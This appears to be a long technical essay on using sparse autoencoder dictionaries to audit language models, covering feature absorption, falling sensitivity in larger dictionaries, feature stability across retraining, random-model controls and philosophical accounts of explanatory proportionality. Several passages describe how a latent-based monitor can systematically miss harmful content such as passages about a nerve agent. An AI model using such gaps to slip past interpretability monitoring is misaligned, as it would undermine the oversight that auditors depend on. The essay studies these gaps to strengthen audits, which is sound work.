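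The most relevant evidence comes from *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which compares dictionaries trained on clinical text with general ones from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and linear formulas could predict less of it. The general dictionaries' error still contained linear structure that latents could have represented. This pattern held at several dictionary sizes and values of L0, which suggests that specialised training recovers concepts that general training leaves out.

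That result concerns reconstruction, and an auditor would still want evidence that a specialised dictionary can reveal a particular concept that a general one missed. Clinical text is also much easier to collect than text about AI systems deceiving their developers. And the auditor has to name the danger in advance, so this approach does little to help find unknown problems.

The training text should resemble the audit in form as well as subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which proposes specialised dictionaries for rare concepts, cites evidence that latents trained on passages of one length do not carry over to longer ones. A dictionary trained on short extracts about the right topic could therefore still fail on long conversations.

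### Feature absorption in a model with four concepts

A larger general dictionary can split a concept into several latents, which is manageable if the auditor can find and pool them all. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still has a plausible label and convincing examples, but fails to activate on some inputs that contain the concept.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this with artificial activations built from four concepts. Each concept had a strength of 1 and a direction at right angles to the others. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts appeared independently, a dictionary of four latents recovered them perfectly.

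The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts, the "child", appear only when the common one, the "parent", was also present. The child still appeared in 5% of inputs. After training on this data, the parent latent fired when the parent appeared alone. When both appeared, the child latent fired instead and output the sum of both directions. The latents for the other two concepts were unaffected.

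The reconstruction was as good as before and the parent latent's precision was perfect, but the latent now missed 5 of every 25 cases of its concept, a recall of 0.8.

The training loss rewards this for the same reason as in the labrador example, and Chanin and colleagues prove that even partial absorption lowers the penalty. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder compares the activation with $p - \delta c$ for the parent latent and with $c$ for the child latent. The parent latent writes $p$, and the child latent writes $c + \delta p$. When both concepts are present, the parent latent fires at strength $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at strength 1, so the reconstruction is

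$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This is exact for every value of $\delta$, but the total strength of the two latents is $2 - \delta$, which falls as absorption increases. In the four-concept example, both concepts are present in 5% of inputs and the parent alone in 20%, so the average penalty is

$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20$$

The sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. It still falls, but by less, if it also counts the length of a latent's direction, as it did for the labrador. The dictionary has enough latents for all four concepts, so the sparsity penalty causes the problem here, not a lack of room.

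Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on a typical input with both concepts, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire. In another version, where the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. An auditor who filters out weak activations as noise could therefore miss cases in which the latent does fire.

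### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying the first letter of a word, because they could identify that concept's true cases with certainty. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter and compared the probes with the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries.

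In a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall into one number,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

so a score of 0.81 is compatible with a recall as low as 0.68. The latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

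Another latent, which fired on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", carried the missing information. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally did, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the first letter, even though its label would mention only the word.

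A "nerve agents" latent might not fire on a passage about sarin because a separate "sarin" latent fires instead. An auditor who reads every active latent might notice the "sarin" latent because its label is alarming, but a monitor that tracks only the "nerve agents" latent would miss the passage. The auditor would also miss it if the "sarin" latent had a harmless-looking label, such as a trade name or a code word.

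### Absorption, dictionary size and L0

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption increased as dictionaries grew and as L0 fell. They mainly compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but also found absorption in dictionaries they trained for small Qwen and Llama models.

The researchers first accounted for ordinary splitting. In one dictionary, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with an uppercase "L". A classifier using both had a clearly higher F1 than one using either alone, so the researchers counted both as latents for the letter. They then looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed only if a single other latent had by far the largest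 effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction overlapped with the probe's.

These conditions make the rate a conservative estimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing information. The method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the first-letter information to another token by about that point.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, measures absorption differently. It calculates how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, without setting latents to zero (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent for S misses 3 of 10 words and other latents cover all three, so the absorption score is 30%. Scores from the two methods are not directly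 comparable, so an audit report should state which method it uses.

L0 has a more complicated effect on detection than on absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. No latent performed as well as the linear probe.

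The best L0 also varies by concept, which the averages don't show. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while those for some other letters did best at an L0 of 30 to 50. An auditor who chooses L0 by testing a common concept may therefore choose badly for a rare one.

The larger dictionaries were also less useful for changing what the model did. The researchers turned off the latent for a word's real first letter and turned on the latent for another letter. The model was more likely to give the new letter when the latents came from dictionaries with 16,000 latents than from those with 65,000. Results varied a lot between words, from a complete change to none.

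### Sensitivity as dictionaries grow

First letters are an unusual concept, and absorption is only one reason a latent might fail to fire. The test by Tian and colleagues counts misses from any cause. It measures a latent's sensitivity, which is the share of newly written passages on which the latent fires.

Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Tian and colleagues compared 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the average share of missed passages roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers accounted for how often each latent fired.

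They then tested seven designs on two models, using smaller dictionaries with an L0 of about 80. In every design, sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased. The results were too noisy to rank the designs reliably, although the basic design did poorly on both models.

These figures come from common latents. Each latent had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and keep firing on shortened versions of its examples. These filters removed 51% of latents from the dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million. The latents an auditor most needs, those for rare and dangerous concepts, are likely to be among those removed, and their sensitivity could be better or worse.

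A latent can also have high sensitivity but low recall for the auditor's concept. Sensitivity measures how reliably a latent fires on its own concept, which may be only a small part of the auditor's. For example, a latent for nerve agents in news reports could fire on every such report and still miss every chemistry lecture about nerve agents.

### How the misses add up

Suppose a large dictionary splits a harmful concept evenly over ten latents, with each case belonging to exactly one of them. The auditor finds seven of the ten, and each has a recall of 0.8 on its own share of the cases. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever any of the seven fires, the overall recall is

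$$\frac{7}{10} \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

The auditor catches 560 of 1,000 harmful passages. Of the 440 misses, 300 belong to the three latents the auditor never found, and 140 belong to the seven known latents but do not activate them. Finding the other three latents would raise recall to 0.8, whereas getting the seven known latents to activate on all their passages would raise it only to 0.7.

The numbers are invented, but the individual recall of 0.8 is not especially pessimistic. It matches that of the parent latent in the four-concept model and is only a little below the average sensitivity in the million-latent dictionaries. The even split matters more. Overall recall would be 0.72 if the seven known latents covered 90% of the cases, but 0.32 if they covered only 40%. The auditor needs a set of labelled cases collected without using the latents to estimate this share, because examining the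 seven latents cannot reveal it.

Repeated use of the model does not reliably make up for low recall. If each passage had an independent 44% chance of being missed, the chance of missing five in a row would be under 2%. But absorption produces systematic misses. The "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short" because another latent activated on that word instead. A monitor with the same kind of gap could miss all five of a user's questions about one nerve agent.

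### Designs that reduce absorption

Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries have produced the clearest improvement. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares them with several ordinary designs on Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary one that also limits the number of active latents directly. The nested dictionary needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the ordinary one. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

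For a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent for female words that still fired on the name.

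A dictionary whose latents match the true concepts better can have worse reconstruction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested five dictionary designs on artificial data with known concepts. Nested dictionaries matched those concepts best, despite explaining relatively little variance. An auditor who picks the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore pick one that misses more concepts.

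Nesting does not fully solve the problem. An absorption rate of 0.05 still means that one case in 20 goes missing, and Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size in nested designs as well as others. Nesting may also make it easier to lose specific concepts. Zhang and colleagues predict that a nested dictionary with a latent for the parent will stop representing what is specific to each child once the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for three children in an ordinary dictionary. Their argument is heuristic, but their experiments on artificial data showed the predicted shift.

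*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another design, in which a latent can fire only when two underlying units are both active. It tended to have less absorption than an ordinary dictionary at L0 values from 8 to 64, with about the same amount of splitting. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty to training based on patterns of latent activity. Combining it with OrtSAE, an earlier method that constrains the latents' directions, works better than using OrtSAE alone.

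Most of this evidence comes from the first-letter task, which is convenient because everyone agrees on the right answers. Nobody has yet shown that the same designs close the gaps in latents for nerve agents or deception, where the categories are less clear and the cases much rarer. The standard for success is also low for an audit. *Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent with perfect precision could reach that score while missing almost three-quarters of the cases.

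## Which features reappear when the dictionary is retrained?

Suppose an auditor reports that a model has a latent for nerve agents, and a second auditor wants to check the claim. If both use the same downloaded dictionary, the second auditor will find the same latent, but this only confirms that the dictionary contains it. A stronger check is to train a new dictionary on the same model and look for the latent there. If it is missing, the original finding may depend as much on the first dictionary's training run as on the model.

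In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) add that auditors can reuse labels when latents match across runs, instead of relabelling each new dictionary. Outsiders also have some reason to trust a latent that reappears when a developer keeps the dictionary's training text private.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

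Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on the open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a counterpart in a second dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose used a strict test to match latents between two dictionaries. They paired the latents one to one, once by the patterns the encoder detects and once by the directions the decoder writes. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 latents passed. When they compared nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly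 as they added dictionaries, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, and the partner's label was a vague one about characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss a recognisable concept by chance.

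These figures seem to conflict with the 94% match that Leask and colleagues found between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. Those dictionaries were smaller and used the ordinary sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. When Paulo and Belrose tested GPT-2, dictionaries trained with the ordinary penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell when more latents were active at once.

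Every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whom Paulo and Belrose consulted. Agreement between two of these dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence that a feature will reappear after retraining than agreement between two independent runs.

The amount of training data also affects how many features reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the individual latents have settled.

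Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language model activations. But this is an average similarity over all pairs of latents. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, yet half the latents would fall below a 0.7 threshold. They also prove that two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their latents, under ideal conditions that include perfect reconstruction. The proof does not cover real dictionaries, which leave some reconstruction error.

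### How often each latent comes back

Comparing two dictionaries shows only whether a latent reappeared once. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear, using 96 TopK dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Each was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with a billion tokens, and had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64.

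They took one dictionary as the anchor and searched the other 95 for each of its latents. If $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the anchor and $w_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in dictionary $k$, the estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(w_i, w_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if dictionary $k$ has at least one sufficiently similar latent and 0 otherwise. A latent with matches in 76 of the 95 dictionaries has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The average over all latents was about 0.75.

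Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability of a match is at least 0.95 (here, a match in 91 or more dictionaries) and unstable if that probability is at most 0.05 (four matches or fewer). In one set of results for this layer, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. In another, 44.7% were stable and 8.0% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

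Stable and unstable latents tend to respond to different things. Typical labels for unstable latents were 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words' and "first names, especially when preceded by a description or title". Stable latents included one for words related to peace and calmness and another for phrases that refer back to earlier information. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of labels for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

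The stable latents also contribute more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents from the reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones, to allow for their weaker and less frequent firing. Removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly and made the model's predictions modestly worse, while removing the stable ones harmed both much more.

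The proportions of stable and unstable latents depend on the dictionary's design, and more stable designs usually reconstruct less accurately. With an ordinary penalty and an L0 of 62, 81.0% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the dictionary explained 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK at an L0 of 64. JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, fell between them on stability and explained 88.4% at an L0 of 58. Among TopK dictionaries, raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%.

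### Stability and dictionary size

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with TopK dictionaries of three sizes, on three layers of each of three models:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 32,768 | Stable, 65,536 | Unstable, 16,384 | Unstable, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
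| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

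Dictionary size has no uniform effect on stability. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases. It fell from 68.1% to 50.9% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, but rose from 33.9% to 38.7% at layer 4 of GPT-2. The unstable share rose in five cases and fell in four, and the direction can differ between layers of the same model. In Pythia-160M, it fell by almost two-thirds at layer 4 and rose more than sevenfold at layer 7. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a dictionary's stability at one layer will hold at another layer or for a larger dictionary.

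At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary had about 11,200 stable latents and about 80 unstable ones, while the largest had about 33,400 stable latents and about 1,300 unstable ones. The largest dictionary therefore had three times as many reproducible latents, but any one of its latents was less likely to be reproducible.

Paulo and Belrose found a simpler pattern in Pythia 160M, where larger dictionaries overlapped less. Their dictionaries were trained on the output of one component of a layer, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries in the reappearance study were trained on the running total passed from layer to layer. That may explain some of the difference in results, but neither study isolates the cause.

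### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary covers the same information. People can describe any position on a floor by combining one arrow pointing north and one pointing east, or by combining the same two arrows turned by 30 degrees. The two pairs share no arrows. The floor is a subspace, the set of all points that combinations of certain directions can reach. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are like these arrows, with different runs producing different directions within the same subspace.

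A test of the idea used artificial activations with 32 dimensions, built from 100 known directions. Eighty of the directions were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and the latents matched them poorly. Yet the planes the dictionaries found were much more alike than expected by chance.

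Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group of latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions their directions use. It was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable group also described another dictionary's unstable group almost as well as that group's own main directions did.

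A second auditor who cannot find a latent could therefore check whether a combination of latents in the new dictionary reproduces its direction. But success would be weak evidence, since 59% of 768 is about 450 dimensions, compared with two in the artificial plane, and a region that large contains a great many directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

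The artificial data retained some information about the individual directions in the plane. The researchers took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the original latents were. The clustering required knowing how many directions to look for, which nobody knows for a real model.

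### Predicting stability from a single run

Few auditors can train 96 dictionaries. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether one run is enough to predict which latents will reappear. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then tested whether a simple classifier could separate the two groups using six statistics from a single dictionary.

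The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Firing frequency scored only 0.610. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, which scored 0.816. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

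Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run represents with many latents.

A stable latent's match in another dictionary appears to be the same latent, not just a neighbour. Lim and colleagues tested this because almost any latent in a crowded region might have a similar enough counterpart in another dictionary. They compared when the matched latents fired, and the typical correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, while for the second-closest latent it was no higher than 0.03. When they rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but breaks any real correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance.

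The classifier also worked on other models, with some adjustment. Without retraining, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410m, compared with 0.831 for a classifier trained on that model. On GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to that model. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. An auditor could use such a classifier to decide which latents to check first in a second run.

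The study by Lim and colleagues would not help with the rarest latents, because it left out any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would fire about once in that sample.

### Controls with random models and random dictionaries

Reappearance is useful partly because other signs of quality can be misleading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Such a model has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned concepts should be much lower for it. But in many settings, the labels for its latents scored about as well as those for the trained model's latents, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each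 occurrence of a word entered the model as new random noise.

Latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. Even a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so a dictionary can have a latent for "Tor" and a language model can label it correctly. The label then describes the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that latents became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones.

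Gerasimov and colleagues used the same control to test reappearance. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds, although many labels still scored well. A trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable latents. This is the best evidence that stability reflects something the model learned, though it comes from one small model.

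A second control randomises parts of the dictionary and leaves the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some dictionaries with decoder directions frozen at random values, others with frozen encoder patterns, and others whose decoder directions could turn only slightly from their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, the best of these baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

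JumpReLU dictionaries whose directions were drawn uniformly at random and then frozen scored 0.702 on detecting a concept with one latent, while fully trained ones scored 0.704. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two sets of random directions have practically no chance of containing a pair with a similarity of 0.7, so none of the random latents would reappear under a new seed. An auditor looking only at the detection score could not tell them from trained ones.

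Larger dictionaries make this problem worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the same effect with labelled photographs of birds, where a larger pool of latents made chance matches more likely. An auditor who searches a million latents for the one that best fits 50 examples of deception should test that latent on new examples.

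Training did improve the dictionaries' scores. Trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than random baselines in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent detection and 20 of 30 on targeted changes. The baseline closest to the trained dictionaries in reconstruction also learned a good deal, since only its decoder directions were restricted, and those could still turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the use of these scores as proof that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

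### Does "stable" mean "real"?

A stable latent is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point, but it could still be a product of the training method, because every run minimises the same loss. If a "blue square" latent gives a lower loss than separate latents for blue and square, many runs may learn the composite. A general latent could also fail to activate on the same cases in every run, for the same reason that the "starts with S" latent failed to activate on "short". Two auditors who used the same method would then make the same mistake, so agreement between different methods would be stronger evidence.

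Features may also reappear less often in practice than in these studies. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every dictionary on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the latents easier to match, and a second auditor may not have the original text.

A latent that reappears when the dictionary is retrained on different text may still not affect what the model does. Matched latents fire on the same tokens, but Lim and colleagues did not test whether they play the same causal role. The removal experiment on GPT-2 showed that stable latents matter as a group, but not whether a particular latent contributes to a particular behaviour.

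### Can an auditor ignore the unstable latents?

Unstable latents mostly correspond to fragments of words, and removing them does little harm. They also fire less often than stable latents, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. An auditor who keeps only stable latents will therefore tend to discard rarer concepts along with the fragments.

The removal experiment does not show whether that loss matters to an audit, because it measured average damage over ordinary text, and removing a latent for a rare danger would barely change that average. Rarity is also an imperfect guide to whether a latent will reappear. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents with no counterpart fired least often, but many other unmatched latents fired more often than the fully matched ones.

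None of these studies tested whether latents for dangerous concepts are stable. Most of the dictionaries were probably too small to have latents for the rarest of these concepts. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet also held for GPT-2, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would have an even chance of containing one for a concept that occurs about once in 16,000 tokens, and many dangerous details are much rarer. Tests on artificial data suggest that dictionaries do worst on rare concepts. Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7–9% of 3,200 known concepts of very different frequencies, and almost all of those recovered were among the most frequent.

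Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several dictionaries trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained fewer unstable latents. Its average label score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary one, but it did slightly worse on two tests that removed chosen latents.

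That method suits an auditor who wants findings that others can reproduce. An auditor searching for unknown dangers may prefer to keep the whole pool, because choosing the most reproducible latents throws away those that only a few runs find. If a latent appears in any given run with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A latent with $p = 0.75$ has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of two runs. For a latent with $p = 0.05$, ten runs give a 40% chance, and reaching 90% takes 45 runs. The auditor would also have to examine many more latents, many of them for fragments of words. A latent that appears in only one run is best treated as a lead. The auditor can collect new examples of the concept and test for it directly in the model's activations, which don't depend on the dictionary's seed.

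## When does a coarser description explain better than a finer one?

A latent for chemical weapons and a latent for sarin can both survive retraining, and both can fire when a model refuses to explain how to make sarin. An auditor explaining the refusal must choose one or justify citing both. Philosophers of science have argued about such choices since the 1970s, mostly using examples about pegs, foxes and pigeons.

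### Pegs, rabbits and pigeons

In 1975 Hilary Putnam asked why a rigid peg will not go through a hole in a rigid board. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* uses a round peg one inch across and a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. The hole's sides are about 0.71 inches long, so the peg is too wide. In principle, someone could also derive this result from the position and motion of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought the geometric explanation was better because it picks out the facts that matter and holds for wood, steel or any other rigid material. The particle calculation would have to be redone for each new peg.

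Alan Garfinkel, a student of Putnam's, made a similar case in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) using the example of a rabbit eaten by a fox. A detailed explanation says that the rabbit crossed that fox's path at a certain place and time. A broader one cites the large number of foxes in the area. The detailed explanation alone might lead someone to conclude that the rabbit would have lived if it had gone another way, which is probably false, because another fox would have caught it. Garfinkel argued that the two explanations answer different questions, since the rabbit's path explains why it died at that spot but the number of foxes is what explains why it died at all.

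Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should contain enough detail to account for the effect and no more, a requirement known as proportionality. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at any shade of red, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo argued that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

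*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) gives Yablo's more exact definition. A property is proportional to an effect if the effect would not have occurred with only a more general property present, and would still have occurred if the property had taken a different specific form. "Red" meets both conditions, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red, and would have pecked at one that was red but not scarlet. "Scarlet" fails the first condition because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. "Coloured" fails the second because the pigeon would not have pecked at some coloured targets, such as blue ones.

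### Woodward's conditions

James Woodward's version belongs to the interventionist theory of causation, on which causes are things one could change in order to change their effects. An intervention is an idealised experiment that alters one variable without affecting the outcome by any other route. Slightly simplified, the account has three conditions:

1. X causes Y in given circumstances if at least one intervention that changes the value of X also changes the value of Y.
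2. Among causal claims about the same effect that meet condition 1, the better one, other things being equal, more fully represents what the effect depends on and implies no dependence that does not exist.
3. A detailed variable D is irrelevant to an effect E, given a coarse variable C, if changes in either can change E, but once C is fixed, no further change in D makes a difference.

Condition 2 is Woodward's form of proportionality, and condition 3 is conditional irrelevance. In symbols, if $E(c, d)$ is the effect when interventions set C to $c$ and D to $d$, condition 3 requires

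$$E(c, d) = E(c, d')$$

for every pair of details $d$ and $d'$ that are compatible with $c$.

Woodward holds that the claim that scarlet caused the pecking is true, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped it. The claim's fault is that it omits what happens with other shades of red. Proportionality is therefore a matter of degree, and a true claim can still do badly on it.

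Conditional irrelevance is a demanding condition. Many arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature, but temperature is a good substitute for the molecular details only if all those arrangements lead to the same effect. Woodward notes that this is almost, though not quite, true of the large-scale behaviour of gases.

When the condition holds, a coarse explanation is allowed but not required. Someone could list every shade in the spectrum and mark which ones make the pigeon peck. On Woodward's account, this list represents the dependence as well as "red" does, though less economically. An earlier version of the condition would have ruled out the list by requiring different values of the cause to produce different effects. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected with a mathematical relation in which X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. It would be odd to fault the claim that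 X = 3 caused Y = 6 just because X = 22 would also have given Y = 6, and Woodward dropped the requirement. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not entirely convinced that the example justifies dropping it.

Woodward also requires that somebody actually produce the explanation. The physicist Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. Knowing that an explanation must follow from a theory is different from having one. Similarly, an auditor with a complete copy of a model's weights does not yet have an explanation of the model's behavior.

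### Does the finer cause do all the work?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges coarse explanations in general. Suppose a monkey reaches for some fruit because it intends to. A state of its brain realises the intention and is sufficient to produce the movement. If the intention is distinct from that brain state, then either every such movement has two complete causes or the intention doesn't cause the movement. Kim rejected the first option as implausible. If the same reasoning applies wherever a finer cause is sufficient, a coarse explanation never cites anything with a causal influence of its own.

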